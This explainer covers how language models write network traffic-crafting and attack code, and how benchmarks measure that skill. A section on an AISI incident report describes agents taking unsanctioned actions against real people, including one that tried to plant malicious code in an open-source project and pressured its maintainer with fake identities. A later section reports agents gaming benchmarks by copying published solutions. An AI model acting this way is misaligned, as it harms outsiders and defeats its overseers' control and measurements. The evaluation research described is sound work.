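# Large language models as aids for writing network attack and traffic-crafting code

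## What must a program that crafts network traffic get right?

Large language models learn from large amounts of text and answer requests in prose or program code. They power assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and some of the code they write builds, sends or alters network traffic. Network engineers use such code to test equipment and find faults, security testers use it to look for weaknesses, and attackers use it to break into systems or knock them offline. In traffic crafting, a program sets the contents, order or timing of network messages itself instead of leaving them to the operating system.

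### Packets, layers and RFCs

Data crosses the internet in packets. Each packet has a payload, which is the content (part of a web page, for example), preceded by one or more headers. A header is a series of fields, each with a fixed meaning, such as the sender's address, the receiver's address or the packet's length. A protocol is the agreed set of rules for the format, order and meaning of messages between machines.

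The Internet Protocol (IP) moves a packet from one machine to another across the networks between them and does little else. Postel (1981), in *Internet Protocol*, left reliability and sequencing to other protocols. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) runs on top of IP and turns separate packets into a reliable, ordered stream, and web and e-mail protocols run on top of TCP. The Internet Control Message Protocol (ICMP) uses IP to carry error reports and simple tests. A local protocol such as Ethernet runs beneath IP and takes the packet to the next machine on its route.

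Each network layer puts its own header in front of the data it receives from the layer above. The University of Aberdeen's *Internet Control Message Protocol (ICMP)* calculates the size of a test message with 1,000 bytes of payload. ICMP adds 8 bytes, IP adds 20, and Ethernet adds 14 in front and 4 at the end, so 1,046 bytes go out on the cable.

Engineers publish the rules in freely available, numbered documents called RFCs ("requests for comments"). Not all RFCs have the same standing. In *Computing the Internet Checksum*, Braden, Borman and Partridge (1988) offered useful programming techniques but stated that the memo was not a standard. RFCs also go out of date. The current TCP specification, *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)*, edited by Eddy, replaces the 1981 original and six later documents. A programmer has to work from the current version, and so does a language model, even though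 it has learned from decades of text about the old one.

### Taking over from the operating system

Most programs that use a network don't build packets themselves. In Postel's model, an application passes its data and a destination address to the machine's internet module. The module writes the IP header, attaches the data and works out where the packet must go next. The local network interface then adds its own header and transmits the result. On a modern computer the internet module is part of the operating system, so the author of a web browser can ignore these headers.

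A traffic-crafting program does some or all of the operating system's packet-building work itself. On Linux, it can open a raw socket, which lets it supply its own IP header. According to the Linux man-pages' *raw(7)*, this requires a special privilege, and the system still always fills in the IP checksum and total length. It also fills in the source address if the program leaves that field at zero.

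Many programmers instead use Scapy, a Python tool. Biondi's *Introduction* explains that the user stacks layers and may put any value in any field. Biondi estimates that describing a packet takes about 60 lines on average in C and one line in Scapy. Scapy needs less code because it fills in defaults. It calculates the checksum and picks a source address unless the user overrides them, and when the user places a TCP layer on an IP layer, it updates the IP field that identifies the next protocol, as Scapy's *Usage* illustrates. The choice of tool therefore matters a good deal in judging a model's skill, because a model can produce a valid packet with Scapy without understanding how a checksum works, while the same task in C would reveal that it lacks this understanding.

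### From one packet to several machines

Language models, like human programmers, make mistakes in this work, but some parts of it are much harder than others. The easiest is the layout of the fields. A harmless example is the ICMP echo request, the message that the common "ping" command sends to check whether another machine answers. Postel (1981), in *Internet Control Message Protocol*, laid it out as follows, here with no payload:

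| Field | Size | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | 8 bits | 8 (echo request) |
| Code | 8 bits | 0 |
| Checksum | 16 bits | still to compute |
| Identifier | 16 bits | 1 |
| Sequence number | 16 bits | 1 |

The program must put every value in the right place, at the right size and in the right unit. The units are surprisingly easy to get wrong. The IP header gives its own length in four-byte blocks, the length of the whole packet in bytes, and a fragment's position in eight-byte blocks. An ordinary 20-byte header therefore has the value 5 in its length field, which is only four bits wide and could not hold the number 20.

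The program must also put the bytes in the right order when a number takes up more than one. Internet protocols put the most significant byte first, whereas i386 processors store the least significant byte first, as the Linux man-pages' *byteorder(3)* notes. The C library has standard functions to convert between the two. If a program on an i386 machine doesn't convert the port number, which identifies the service a packet is for, port 80 becomes port 20480. Port 80, commonly used by web servers, is 0x0050 in hexadecimal, where each pair of digits after the 0x prefix represents one byte, and swapping those bytes gives 0x5000, or 20480.

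If a program swaps the two bytes of port number 80, the packet carries 20480 instead. Because 20480 is also a valid port number, nothing in the packet reveals the error, and the packet goes to the wrong service or to none. The same error does no harm in the identifier of an echo request. An identifier of 1 becomes 256, the other machine returns 256 unchanged, and the ping succeeds. A program can therefore pass a test with one protocol and still contain a fault that breaks it with another.

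The checksum is a number that the sender computes from the packet's bytes so that the receiver can detect damage. Braden and colleagues describe the method in three steps. The sender clears the checksum field and treats the bytes as a series of 16-bit words. It adds the words in one's complement arithmetic, which means that any carry out of the top of the 16 bits goes back in at the bottom. It then flips every bit of the sum and stores the result. For the echo request above, the words are

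0x0800 + 0x0000 + 0x0001 + 0x0001 = 0x0802,

and flipping every bit of 0x0802 gives 0xF7FD. The receiver adds up the same words with the checksum included. Since 0x0802 + 0xF7FD = 0xFFFF, which is all ones, the message passes.

This sum is too small to produce a carry. In a longer example from Braden and colleagues, 0x0001, 0xF203, 0xF4F5 and 0xF6F7 add up to 0x2DDF0, and adding the leading 2 to the low 16 bits gives 0xDDF2. A program that drops the carry will pass a test on the short message but fail on the longer one. It is also easy to forget to clear the checksum field before the calculation. If the finished echo request goes through the procedure again with 0xF7FD still in place, the result is 0x0000, and the receiver will reject the message. Byte order is not a problem here, because swapping the bytes of every word only swaps the bytes of the sum.

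The TCP checksum covers the TCP header and data, plus the source and destination addresses, the protocol number and the length of the TCP part. The addresses and protocol number come from the IP header, and the length isn't stored in any field. A test engineer who changes one address in a packet capture (a recording of network traffic) before replaying it must therefore correct both the IP and TCP checksums.

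A program can prepare all its messages in advance for a stateless protocol such as IP, which treats every packet as unrelated to the others. TCP is stateful, which means that the correct next message depends on what the two sides have exchanged so far. It numbers every byte of the stream, and each side chooses its own starting number. If a client opens a connection with the number 1000, the server acknowledges 1001, the next number it expects, and announces its own starting number, perhaps 5000. The client must then acknowledge 5001. It cannot work that out beforehand, because Eddy's specification recommends that machines derive the starting number from a clock and a secret key so that outsiders cannot guess it. The program therefore has to extract the server's number from the reply and use it to build the next packet.

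A TCP connection can pass through up to eleven named states between opening and closing, and a program that crafts its own packets must track which state it is in. Scapy includes a TCP client that does this with seven states. Without such a client, the operating system ends the connection even if every packet the program built is correct, a problem that Scapy's *Troubleshooting* lists among its common questions. The system has no record of the connection Scapy opened, so it responds to the server's reply with a reset.

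The program must also get timing right, which is hard to check by reading the code. A machine reassembling a fragmented packet waits a limited time for the missing pieces before discarding the rest. TCP sequence numbers run out and restart from zero after 4.5 hours at 2 megabits per second, but after 34 seconds at 1 gigabit per second. At the higher speed, a receiver could mistake a delayed old packet for a new one unless both sides also use timestamps, so a program that works well on a slow link may work badly on a fast one.

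The hardest thing to get right is how several machines behave together. Traceroute, an ordinary diagnostic program, depends on this. Every IP packet carries a "time to live" value, which each machine on the route reduces. The machine at which it reaches zero discards the packet and may send back an ICMP message with its own address as the sender. Traceroute collects the addresses along the path by starting with low values and raising them. The specification makes this message optional, so a machine that doesn't send one leaves a gap in the list that no improvement to the program can fill.

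Many attacks also depend on how machines interact. *ProtoArena* (Miao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents 80 small test networks built around weaknesses that arise when machines differ in how they read messages, in their timing, in the information they store or in which machines they trust. In one example, a front server receives web requests and passes them to a second server behind it. If the two servers use different rules to decide where one request ends and the next begins, an attacker may get the rear server to act on something that the front server never recognised as a request. Inspecting either server alone might reveal no fault. Changes in configuration or timing can also determine whether the attack works, so a program that sends flawless packets may still fail to produce its security effect, the observable harm that the attack is meant to cause.

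### Attack classes and dual use

Six terms for kinds of attack come up throughout the research on this subject.

- Denial of service makes a service unavailable by exhausting its capacity.
- Amplification turns a small stream of requests into a much larger stream of traffic that other machines send to the victim.
- Spoofing gives a message a false sender, such as a source address that belongs to another machine.
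- Poisoning plants false data in a store that other machines rely on, such as a server's saved records of which name goes with which address.
- Message smuggling hides one message inside another by exploiting a disagreement between two machines about where a message ends.
- A downgrade pushes two machines into an older or weaker form of a protocol when both support a better one.

The code behind these attacks is dual use, meaning it can serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Biondi lists unit tests, route tracing, network discovery and attacks together as ordinary tasks for Scapy. Fault finding is the clearest peaceful use. Cybergibbons' *Investigating a tricky network problem with Python, Scapy and other network tools* describes connections that failed without any reply. A capture on the client's side showed repeated connection requests, but none appeared in the capture on the server's side,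 which pointed to a fault in the network between them rather than in the server software.

Legitimate programs sometimes have to send malformed packets, so a malformed packet alone does not mark a program as an attack. Eddy's specification requires every TCP implementation to cope with an option whose stated length is illegal, such as zero, and the only way to test whether a product does so is to send it such an option. A manufacturer might send that packet to test its own product, and an attacker might send the same bytes to damage a faulty one. The two cases differ only in who owns the target and whether the owner has given permission. Neither fact appears in the code, which makes it difficult to get a language model to help with one case and refuse the other.

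### One answer or an agent

A language model asked for a traffic-crafting program may return the code and do nothing more. An agent is a model that runs programs, receives the results and continues on its own. The agents that Miao and colleagues tested could probe the machines available to them, write and run programs, and revise those programs based on the machines' replies.

A model that answers once can write a program that reacts to the network, such as a TCP client that reads the server's initial sequence number and acknowledges it correctly, but the model cannot find out that the client has a swapped byte. An agent could in principle discover the error, using some clues that networks provide. For example, under Postel's rules for ICMP, a machine that discards a packet over a bad header value may send back a message that identifies the byte at fault.

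Often, though, the sender gets no reply. A receiver drops a packet with a bad IP checksum and doesn't have to report it. Silence may also mean a wrong port, a firewall or a lost packet. Even a reply can mislead. Biondi complains of scanning tools that see an ICMP "destination unreachable" message and report that a firewall blocked the port, when there may have been no machine at that address. An agent has to make the same kind of inference from the same limited evidence, and a wrong guess leads it to change code that was already correct.

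Feedback helps most with the harder requirements. RFCs specify header layouts and checksum rules, and a model may have learned them there. How long a particular server waits, or how two particular machines divide up a stream of requests, depends on the installation, and a program's author can learn it only by sending something and watching what happens. An agent does this without a person at each step, so it also decides which packets to send and to whom, which whoever ran the code used to decide.

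## How is skill at writing such code measured?

A model asked for traffic-crafting code may refuse, write a program that crashes, or write one that sends well-formed packets that have no effect on their target. Tests can be ordered by how many of these failures they check for.

| What the test checks | How the tester checks it | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model agrees to help | A person or another model reads the answer | Whether the code works |
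| The code runs | The tester executes it and looks for errors | Whether it sends the right packets |
| The packets are correct on the wire | The tester records the traffic and compares it with the task and the RFC | Whether the packets affect the target |
| The security effect occurs | The tester inspects the target, for example for a false record that it has accepted | Whether the attack works on other set-ups or gets past defences |
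| A whole network is compromised | The tester checks whether an agent reached a set goal in a cyber range, a simulated network for testing attacks safely | Whether the agent could do the same to a real organisation whose staff respond |

Higher-level tests do not always cover the skills measured by lower-level ones. An agent might take over a simulated network with a stolen password and never build a packet, so even complete success can be weak evidence of skill at traffic crafting. Failure is just as hard to interpret, because the final score is the same whether the cause was a refusal, a swapped byte or a bad plan.

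### From reading answers to running code

The best-known early test, Meta's CyberSecEval, measured skill only at the most basic level. In *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) asked seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families for help with cyberattacks. Security professionals wrote sentence fragments, the team combined them into requests, and a language model reworded the requests to add variety. The final set had 1,000 requests, 100 for each of ten categories in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. A second language model judged the answers, counting an answer as helpful if it responded directly to the request and contributed significantly to completing it. By this measure, the models complied with 53% of requests on average, and those built for coding complied more often than the others.

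The judge made mistakes. Its precision was 94%, meaning that 94% of the answers it marked as helpful to an attacker really were. Its recall was 84%, meaning that it caught 84% of all the helpful answers. If those rates held across the whole set, the true rate of compliance was

0.53 × 0.94 / 0.84 ≈ 0.59,

or about six points higher than the published figure. A gap of a few points between two models could therefore come from the judge alone. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of 13 sets of malicious-code requests, adds that the first CyberSecEval paper gives no figure for agreement between human raters. Without one, it is hard to know how much the correct answers depended on who did the labelling.

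A bigger limitation is that nobody ran the attack code. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledged that a model might comply with a request for complex, novel malware without producing anything effective. The 53% therefore measures willingness to give a plausible answer, which is useful for judging safeguards but is weak evidence of skill.

CyberSecEval also tested whether models write insecure code in ordinary programming. In that test, Bhatt and colleagues judged the quality of the code by comparing it with code that people had written, using BLEU, a measure of textual overlap from machine translation. Overlap is a poor measure of the quality of network code. A program that skips the byte-order conversion may differ from a correct one by a single function call, so it would score almost perfectly and still send its packets to the wrong port. A Scapy program and a C program that send identical packets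 would score poorly against each other because they have hardly any text in common.

Running the program reveals crashes but not a wrong port number, because a packet with the wrong port is still sent without an error. A tester has to record the traffic and check it with software that the model did not write. The choice of test messages also matters, because a simple ping can hide both a dropped carry and a swapped byte.

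Meta published two more versions of CyberSecEval by August 2024, and the series came to include tests of autonomous attacks, according to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*. By then, other researchers had begun connecting models to live targets and letting them act.

### What researchers test agents on

*Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviews 19 papers from 2023 to 2025 that describe 18 systems for breaking into computers with a language model. Each system consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Some scaffolds add a separate planner, and others reduce what the model has to keep track of. A score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and the same model may do better or worse with another scaffold.

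All but two of the papers used single machines as targets. That rules out many of the attacks that matter most here, because they require two servers that interpret the end of the same message differently. Happe and Cito also sorted the targets into Linux, Windows, web and other systems, with no category for network protocols. Most of this work measures skill at breaking into a machine, which an agent can often do with existing tools that build the packets for it.

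The testbeds were small, ranging from 1 to 200 tasks with a median of 15. On a 15-task testbed, one extra success raises the score by almost seven percentage points. The median paper compared three models.

Every paper reported whether each task succeeded or failed, but only six broke the tasks into steps, and they had no common definition of a step. One of the six, AutoPenBench, gives credit for milestones toward a reference solution. A language model matches the agent's log against the milestones, and people check the result. The milestones help show where an agent failed, but an agent that takes a different route to the goal may miss milestones it didn't need.

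Many of the tasks come from capture-the-flag contests, in which a player exploits a weakness to obtain a secret piece of text, the flag. Happe and Cito warn that such puzzles may not represent real penetration tests, in which a client pays testers to attack its systems. Flags suit break-ins because they prove that an agent gained access to something secret, but they don't work for denial of service, which reveals no secret. To score that, the tester has to measure whether ordinary users can still reach the service.

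### A denial-of-service study

A 2025 student project failed to measure this skill. La Rotta Espinosa, in a 14-week mentoring programme, asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 to write Python code for distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target from many machines. The study had eight experiments, two under each of four conditions, and each model made three attempts per experiment. The target was a small local web server, also written in Python, that logged every request and answered with a simple message.

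All four models reached a 100% success rate in one condition, and DeepSeek R1 stayed between 99.64% and 100% throughout. The lowest rates that La Rotta Espinosa highlights are 66.67% for GPT-4 and 50% for Claude 3.7, both in a single condition.

These percentages rest on very few attempts. Two experiments with three attempts each make six attempts per model in each condition, so 50% would mean three successes and 66.67% would mean four. A 95% confidence interval for three out of six runs from about 12% to 88%. Even six out of six proves little, since a model that succeeds 61% of the time will do that about once in twenty tries. The study used a formula that hides this uncertainty. It calculates the interval as

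μ ± 1.96 × σ / √n,

where μ is the average, σ the standard deviation and n the number of attempts. If all six attempts succeed, σ is zero and the interval shrinks to exactly 100%. The formula relies on a large sample, which six attempts are not, and three of those six repeated the same prompt, so they were not fully independent either.

It is also unclear what counted as a success. Six attempts that each either work or fail cannot average 99.64%, so that figure is probably based on something smaller, such as individual requests. La Rotta Espinosa reports that Claude 3.7 had a 50% success rate in one condition, but also that it blocked the attempts in that condition immediately, with an impact of zero seconds. These results seem incompatible if success means that an attack reached the server and harmed it. If refusals count as failures, the success rate also doesn't separate a model's refusals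 from its inability to do the task.

The study measured impact by how long a program spent sending traffic. For DeepSeek R1 in one condition, this ranged from 0.06 to 1,417 seconds. But a program could send requests for 20 minutes while the server answered every one. The study describes no second client trying to load a page during that time, so it has no direct measure of denial of service.

A local test also lacks the defences a commercial website may have, such as limiting the number of requests from each source, spreading visitors over many servers and filtering traffic before it arrives. It doesn't reproduce the "distributed" part of the attack either, which depends on controlling many machines and has little to do with writing a program.

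To test evasion, La Rotta Espinosa submitted the programs to VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware, and none of them set off an alert. This does not show whether a firewall or traffic filter would have detected the flood, because a website under attack receives the program's traffic, not the program itself.

The results support the modest conclusion that these models often agreed to write the code, and that much of it ran and reached a server. This is weak evidence of traffic-crafting skill, because the operating system normally builds the packets for web requests.

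### Self-reports, memory and shortcuts

Even with more attempts and a better target, a test can give the wrong result if the tester relies on the agent's own account, because an agent can be wrong about its success without any intent to deceive. For example, an agent might try to plant a false record in a server, receive no error and report that the attack worked. But the server may have ignored the message. To check, the tester has to query the server from another machine. ProtoArena includes independent verification of this kind.

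Memorization is harder to rule out. People publish solutions to capture-the-flag puzzles, and models learn from the web, so an agent may recall an answer that it could not have worked out. Happe and Cito value public tasks because other researchers can repeat the experiment, but solutions to those tasks can enter the training data. Keeping tasks private avoids this but makes experiments harder to repeat. Their review includes three researcher-built testbeds that were described too roughly for anyone else to rebuild accurately.

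An agent may also find a shortcut in the test. For example, a test might require a program that opens a TCP connection with packets it builds itself, but pass any program whose connection the server accepts. An agent could pass this test by having the operating system open the connection, without building any packets itself.

In July 2026, Shao, Chen and colleagues published *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, an audit of 15 agent benchmarks for such shortcuts. The audit covered 2,385 traces, the records of what an agent did, what it submitted and how it scored. The researchers counted a flaw only if the test left a shortcut open and the resulting score overstated the agent's ability. They did not count cases where an agent opened a hidden file but did not use it. A language model examined the evidence, and software then checked its findings against the records.

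Frontier Science had the highest share of flawed traces, at 67.0% (331 of 494 successful runs), mostly because the agent had found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. AutoLab came next, with 24 flawed traces out of 36. No other benchmark exceeded 21.7%, and five of the audited sets had no flawed traces.

These rates don't show how common cheating is, because Shao and colleagues deliberately picked suspicious-looking traces for five of the sets, which pushes the rates up. But the method also misses cases. Among 53 hand-labelled Frontier Science traces, it caught 29 of the 38 in which the agent had copied a source. The audit also left out three cases in which the model had answered from memory without using tools, so it offers little protection against models recalling published solutions from their training data.

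Where they could, Shao and colleagues measured how much a shortcut raised the score by subtracting the score without it from the score with it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the five differences ranged from 0.447 to 1.00. The smallest was in Frontier Science, where answers that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the rest averaged 0.403. The largest came from a benchmark with a scoring flaw that gave full marks to an empty submission.

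The audited benchmarks cover software repair, web research and similar work, so the percentages don't apply to network attacks. But an attack testbed can have the same flaws, such as leaving its answers readable or accepting the wrong evidence of success. Many of the shortcuts were ordinary actions like searching or saving a result for later, so a rule against cheating would not have stopped them. The tester has to design the test so that only the skill in question leads to a pass.

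### Why isolated tasks mislead about campaigns

Even a sound test of a single task may be a poor guide to how well a model can handle an attack with many steps. Irregular, an AI security company, built the benchmark *CyScenarioBench* to address this problem. The company argues that a model can write code or analyse a network well and still fail when it has to put such tasks in order, choose between branches or recover from its own errors.

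If an attack has ten steps and an agent completes each with 90% probability, it completes all ten only 35% of the time. If it notices every failure and gets one more independent try at each step, its chance of completing the attack rises to 90%. Two agents with the same score on isolated tasks could therefore have very different success rates over a whole attack, depending on how well they recover from failures. In a real attack, a failed step may also raise an alarm or lock an account, making a second try impossible.

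Irregular tests models at three levels. A task is a single skill, a path is a sequence of steps along one branch of an attack, and a campaign is a full simulation with several possible routes. The company studies real incidents and turns the attackers' decisions into attack trees, diagrams that record what must be true before each step can work. It builds new networks around these trees, with simulated employees who vary in how careful they are and monitoring tools that react to the agent. It keeps the scenarios private so that models cannot have learned them beforehand.

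Irregular concludes that tests of isolated tasks underestimate the risk, but the failures it describes suggest that they overestimate it, at least for an agent working alone. A model that can do single tasks but cannot combine them looks more dangerous in such tests than it is. Irregular's conclusion is more plausible when a person is involved, because a model that can explain the next step and fix mistakes might help a beginner complete a whole attack, and no test of separate skills would detect that.

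Irregular's description of CyScenarioBench gives no scores showing how often models fail at combining tasks, and outsiders cannot inspect the private scenarios. The company admits that the simulated networks remain artificial, that its measures of accumulating error are coarse and that the benchmark does not yet fully cover several models working together.

### When a test reaches real people

Greater realism also makes tests more dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents open internet access during cyber tests because human attackers have it too. It also had the developers' misuse filters switched off to measure the models' full ability. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes what happened in July during 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges.

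In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and those running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing data on 28 July, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

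AISI had given the agents the internet connection they used, so they had not broken out of the test environment. AISI points to several causes: the task was hard, nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the permitted scope. The mistake is only part of the explanation, because some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI is unsure how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

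The incident also made the test a less reliable measurement. An agent that reached its goal through an outside software project would have shown a different skill from the one the range was built to test. One agent also left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. The nine Mythos 5 runs therefore can't be treated as nine separate pieces of evidence about how often a model behaves like this.

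AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had made three changes and could resume most testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It tightened control of internet access, which staff must now justify for each test, added monitoring that can block an action during a test, and reassessed how it designs tests. The new design checks include whether an agent can solve the task by the intended route. Later that month, AISI (2026) published an investigation into why the model had exceeded its limits, but maintained that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

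Australian government guidance from 12 November, *Securing AI testing environments*, also warns testers not to rely only on instructions or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends limited permissions, short-lived passwords and keys, and emergency shutdowns that staff have tested.

Tighter controls may also change the results. An agent that cannot freely download tools or look up a protocol's documentation has to work without them or write its own tools, while a real attacker has no such restriction. A lower score under the new rules could therefore mean that a model is less capable, or only that it had access to fewer resources.

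## Can models write code that builds correct packets and follows a protocol?

Engineers also ask language models for ordinary protocol software, such as a program that answers pings or a test for a new router. These requests are harmless, so a failure usually reflects a lack of skill rather than a refusal. The result is also easier to check than an attack, because standard software at the other end either accepts the program's packets or doesn't.

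### From an RFC to a running program

The most direct test is to give a model an RFC and ask for a program that implements it. *LLMs Unleashed* (Long, Su and Han, 2026) describes APG (Automated Protocol-Generation), a system that does this in three stages. First, a model reads the RFC and writes a guidebook that lists the protocol's parts, what each does, where the RFC defines it and which functions the code will need. A model then turns the guidebook into C or C++ code. The third stage checks both the guidebook and the code, partly by compiling and running the programs. The models tested were GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-Plus and a coding version of Qwen, all now old.

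The current TCP specification is nearly 270,000 characters long, and Long and colleagues tried several ways of feeding it to a model. Supplying the whole document at once worked best, with Qwen2.5-Plus scoring 0.84 for TCP and 0.72 for QUIC, a newer transport protocol. These scores combine precision and recall, measured against a human-made list of components. Supplying one chapter at a time worked worst, because the model lost the context of earlier chapters and split the protocol into too many small parts. For the coding experiments, the team started from component tables that already covered every standard module, so the coding scores leave out most of the mistakes a model would make in reading the specification.

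Long and colleagues measured whether the code compiles with a "composite success rate":

CSR = DCR + (1 − DCR) × RCR.

DCR is the share of programs that compile without changes, and RCR is the share of the rest that compile after up to three automated fixes. Suppose a model writes ten programs, of which six compile immediately and three of the other four compile after repair. Then DCR is 0.6, RCR is 0.75 and

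CSR = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9,

which simply means that nine of the ten programs compiled in the end. Despite its name, the score contains no information about packets.

Models handled the stateless protocols well. Long and colleagues generated ten ICMP programs and tested each on the eight message types in the RFC, and 78 of the 80 tests passed. Both failures came from one program, which reserved the wrong amount of memory for a variable-length payload and so miscalculated the checksum. All ten programs, including the faulty one, worked with the ordinary ping command.

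The team also generated code for IGMP, which machines use to join group transmissions, and NTP, which synchronises clocks. Both worked with real hosts, although the NTP code failed at first because the model had followed a document for version 1 of the protocol, which modern servers no longer support. A person had to notice that the document was out of date, and switching to version 4 solved the problem.

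An earlier system, Sage, produced working ICMP code in 2021 from grammar rules that experts wrote by hand. APG took about 6 minutes per ICMP program, compared with 19 for Sage, but on IGMP with Qwen2.5 it took 3 minutes, compared with 2 for Sage. APG's main advantage is that nobody has to write new rules for each protocol.

### TCP

Long and colleagues tested three models on implementing TCP, giving them the guidebook alone, the guidebook with excerpts from the RFC, or the guidebook with automatic summaries of the RFC. They generated ten implementations for each of the nine combinations of model and material. The packet structure was right in every combination, but the other scores varied.

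| Model | Added material | State management | Behaviour | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | None | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5 | RFC excerpts | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 | Summaries | 0.82 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-coder | None | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Qwen-coder | RFC excerpts | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Qwen-coder | Summaries | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | None | 0.72 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
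| GPT-4o | RFC excerpts | 0.75 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | Summaries | 0.67 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

State management measures the share of TCP's state transitions that the code covers, and behaviour measures whether its logic is consistent with the protocol, for example in the order of the opening messages. GPT-4o's code always compiled but covered only about 70% of the transitions, so compiling is a poor guide to the other two measures.

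More documentation did not always help. Summaries improved Qwen2.5's code considerably, while raw excerpts cut the coding model's behaviour score from 0.95 to 0.56. Long and colleagues suspect that the extra text was longer than this model handles well or conflicted with patterns it learned in training. Because they had only ten implementations per combination, they advise readers to treat the scores as qualitative, so small differences in the table mean little.

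The perfect score for packet structure shows only that the code defines the right fields. When Long and colleagues connected the programs to the TCP software in the Linux kernel, they found wrong checksums and swapped bytes in packets whose layout was correct.

### Four kinds of error

In these live tests, the generated programs built their own TCP packets through raw sockets and had to open a connection with the kernel, exchange data and close the connection. The team recorded the traffic and found four recurring problems.

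The models had trouble with checksums. Long and colleagues suggest that RFCs seldom explain the calculation in detail, so the model has to rely on what it already knows. That explanation is doubtful for TCP, because its specification does define the calculation. They also suggest, more convincingly, that the model reproduces a familiar checksum routine without adapting it to the protocol. A routine that is correct for ICMP gives the wrong answer for TCP if it leaves out the IP addresses. The team stopped asking the models for this function and instead supplied a library of handwritten checksum code for several protocols.

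The models also often left out the conversion between the processor's byte order and the network's, which makes TCP connections fail. For example, if a program on an i386 machine sends 1000 as its starting sequence number without converting it, the four bytes arrive in reverse order and the server reads 3,892,510,720. The server accepts this as a valid starting number, adds one and acknowledges 3,892,510,721. The program, again without conversion, reads the reply as 16,778,216 instead of 1001, so the connection fails. Explicit instructions to convert every multi-byte field made the error much rarer but did not eliminate it.

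The generated code kept incrementing sequence numbers incorrectly, even when the byte order was right. A packet with 200 bytes of data should advance the number by 200, and a bare acknowledgement should leave it unchanged. The signals that open and close a connection each count as one, although they carry no data. Telling the model to concentrate on these increments did not fix the errors, so Long and colleagues had to correct the code by hand. *Smart-TCP* (2025) avoids the problem by having a language model choose the next state and action while a conventional calculator works out the numbers.

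The fourth problem came from the RFC itself. Long and colleagues report that its text on closing a connection mentions only sending a FIN, the signal that one side has no more data to send. Its diagram shows FIN and acknowledgement signals sent together, followed by a reply, and then the same exchange in the other direction. Models that followed the text sent a FIN without an acknowledgement, and the other machine did not respond. The team wrote a tool that extracts the sequence from the diagram and adds it to the instructions. This raised the share of signals that the code handled from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen2.5, but only from 0.70 to 0.73 for GPT-4o.

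After all these measures, nine of ten TCP programs could open a connection with the Linux kernel, transfer data and close it. The tenth crashed with a memory error that the team could not fix with a small patch. This 90% success rate is for programs that had a hand-written checksum library, instructions aimed at known mistakes and manual corrections to the sequence numbers. Long and colleagues give no success rate for unaided programs, but it was probably low, since the sequence-number errors appeared consistently.

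This code is still useful to someone who knows TCP, because correcting a few errors takes far less time than writing the whole program. A beginner would get much less from it, because the compiler reports none of the four errors. Finding them requires reading a packet capture and knowing what it should contain.

### Protocols that nobody has published

The models' training data probably included many TCP and ICMP programs, so some of these results could come from memorization. In *Customized User Plane Processing via Code Generating AI Agents*, Ma, Ayan and colleagues (2026) used three protocols they had designed themselves, which makes memorization less likely. They wanted to know whether an AI agent in a future mobile network could take a customer's description of a protocol in ordinary language and write a program to decode the customer's packets and act on them.

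In the simplest protocol, the program reads a priority value in each packet and either queues or discards the packet. The second adds control packets that indicate whether the network is congested, and the program may discard low-priority packets only during congestion. In the third, clients subscribe to topics, and the program must forward each published message to every subscriber of its topic. Ma and colleagues sent real packets to the generated programs and passed a run only if the logged actions fully matched the correct ones.

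The agent passed all 20 runs for each protocol when it used Gemini 2.5 Flash and had both a template of working network code and examples in the protocol description. Removing either the template or the examples led to failures. The simple protocol had only one type of error in each case, and results got worse as the protocols became more complex. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash often failed on the two harder protocols even with both the template and the examples, mostly because it left out several necessary statements.

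In one of the errors, a program put the content length before the topic name in a published message, which made the message unreadable. The correct order is the message type, the length of the topic name, the name, the length of the content and then the content. Suppose the topic is "news" and the content is "hello". The receiver reads a topic length of 4, so it takes the next four bytes, which hold the content length of 5, as the topic. It then reads "news" as the content length, 1,852,143,475 bytes, and waits for data that never arrives.

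Passing 20 out of 20 tests is encouraging, but a model whose programs fail 10% of the time would still do so about one time in eight. The task was also easier than building TCP, because the packets travelled over an ordinary TCP connection. The operating system handled sequence numbers and checksums, and the template supplied the code for connecting. The test ran on a physical host without a working mobile network. Both models are now old, and the large gap between them suggests that such results become outdated quickly.

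### Testing routers and repairing code

Models can also write tests for protocol software. *Automated Network Protocol Testing with LLM Agents* (Wei, Chi and colleagues, 2025) examines router testing, which usually takes an engineer at least a day per test. The engineer reads the protocol's specification, describes a situation to test, writes a script for the testing instrument and configures the router to match. The paper's system, NeTestLLM, uses language models for each of these steps.

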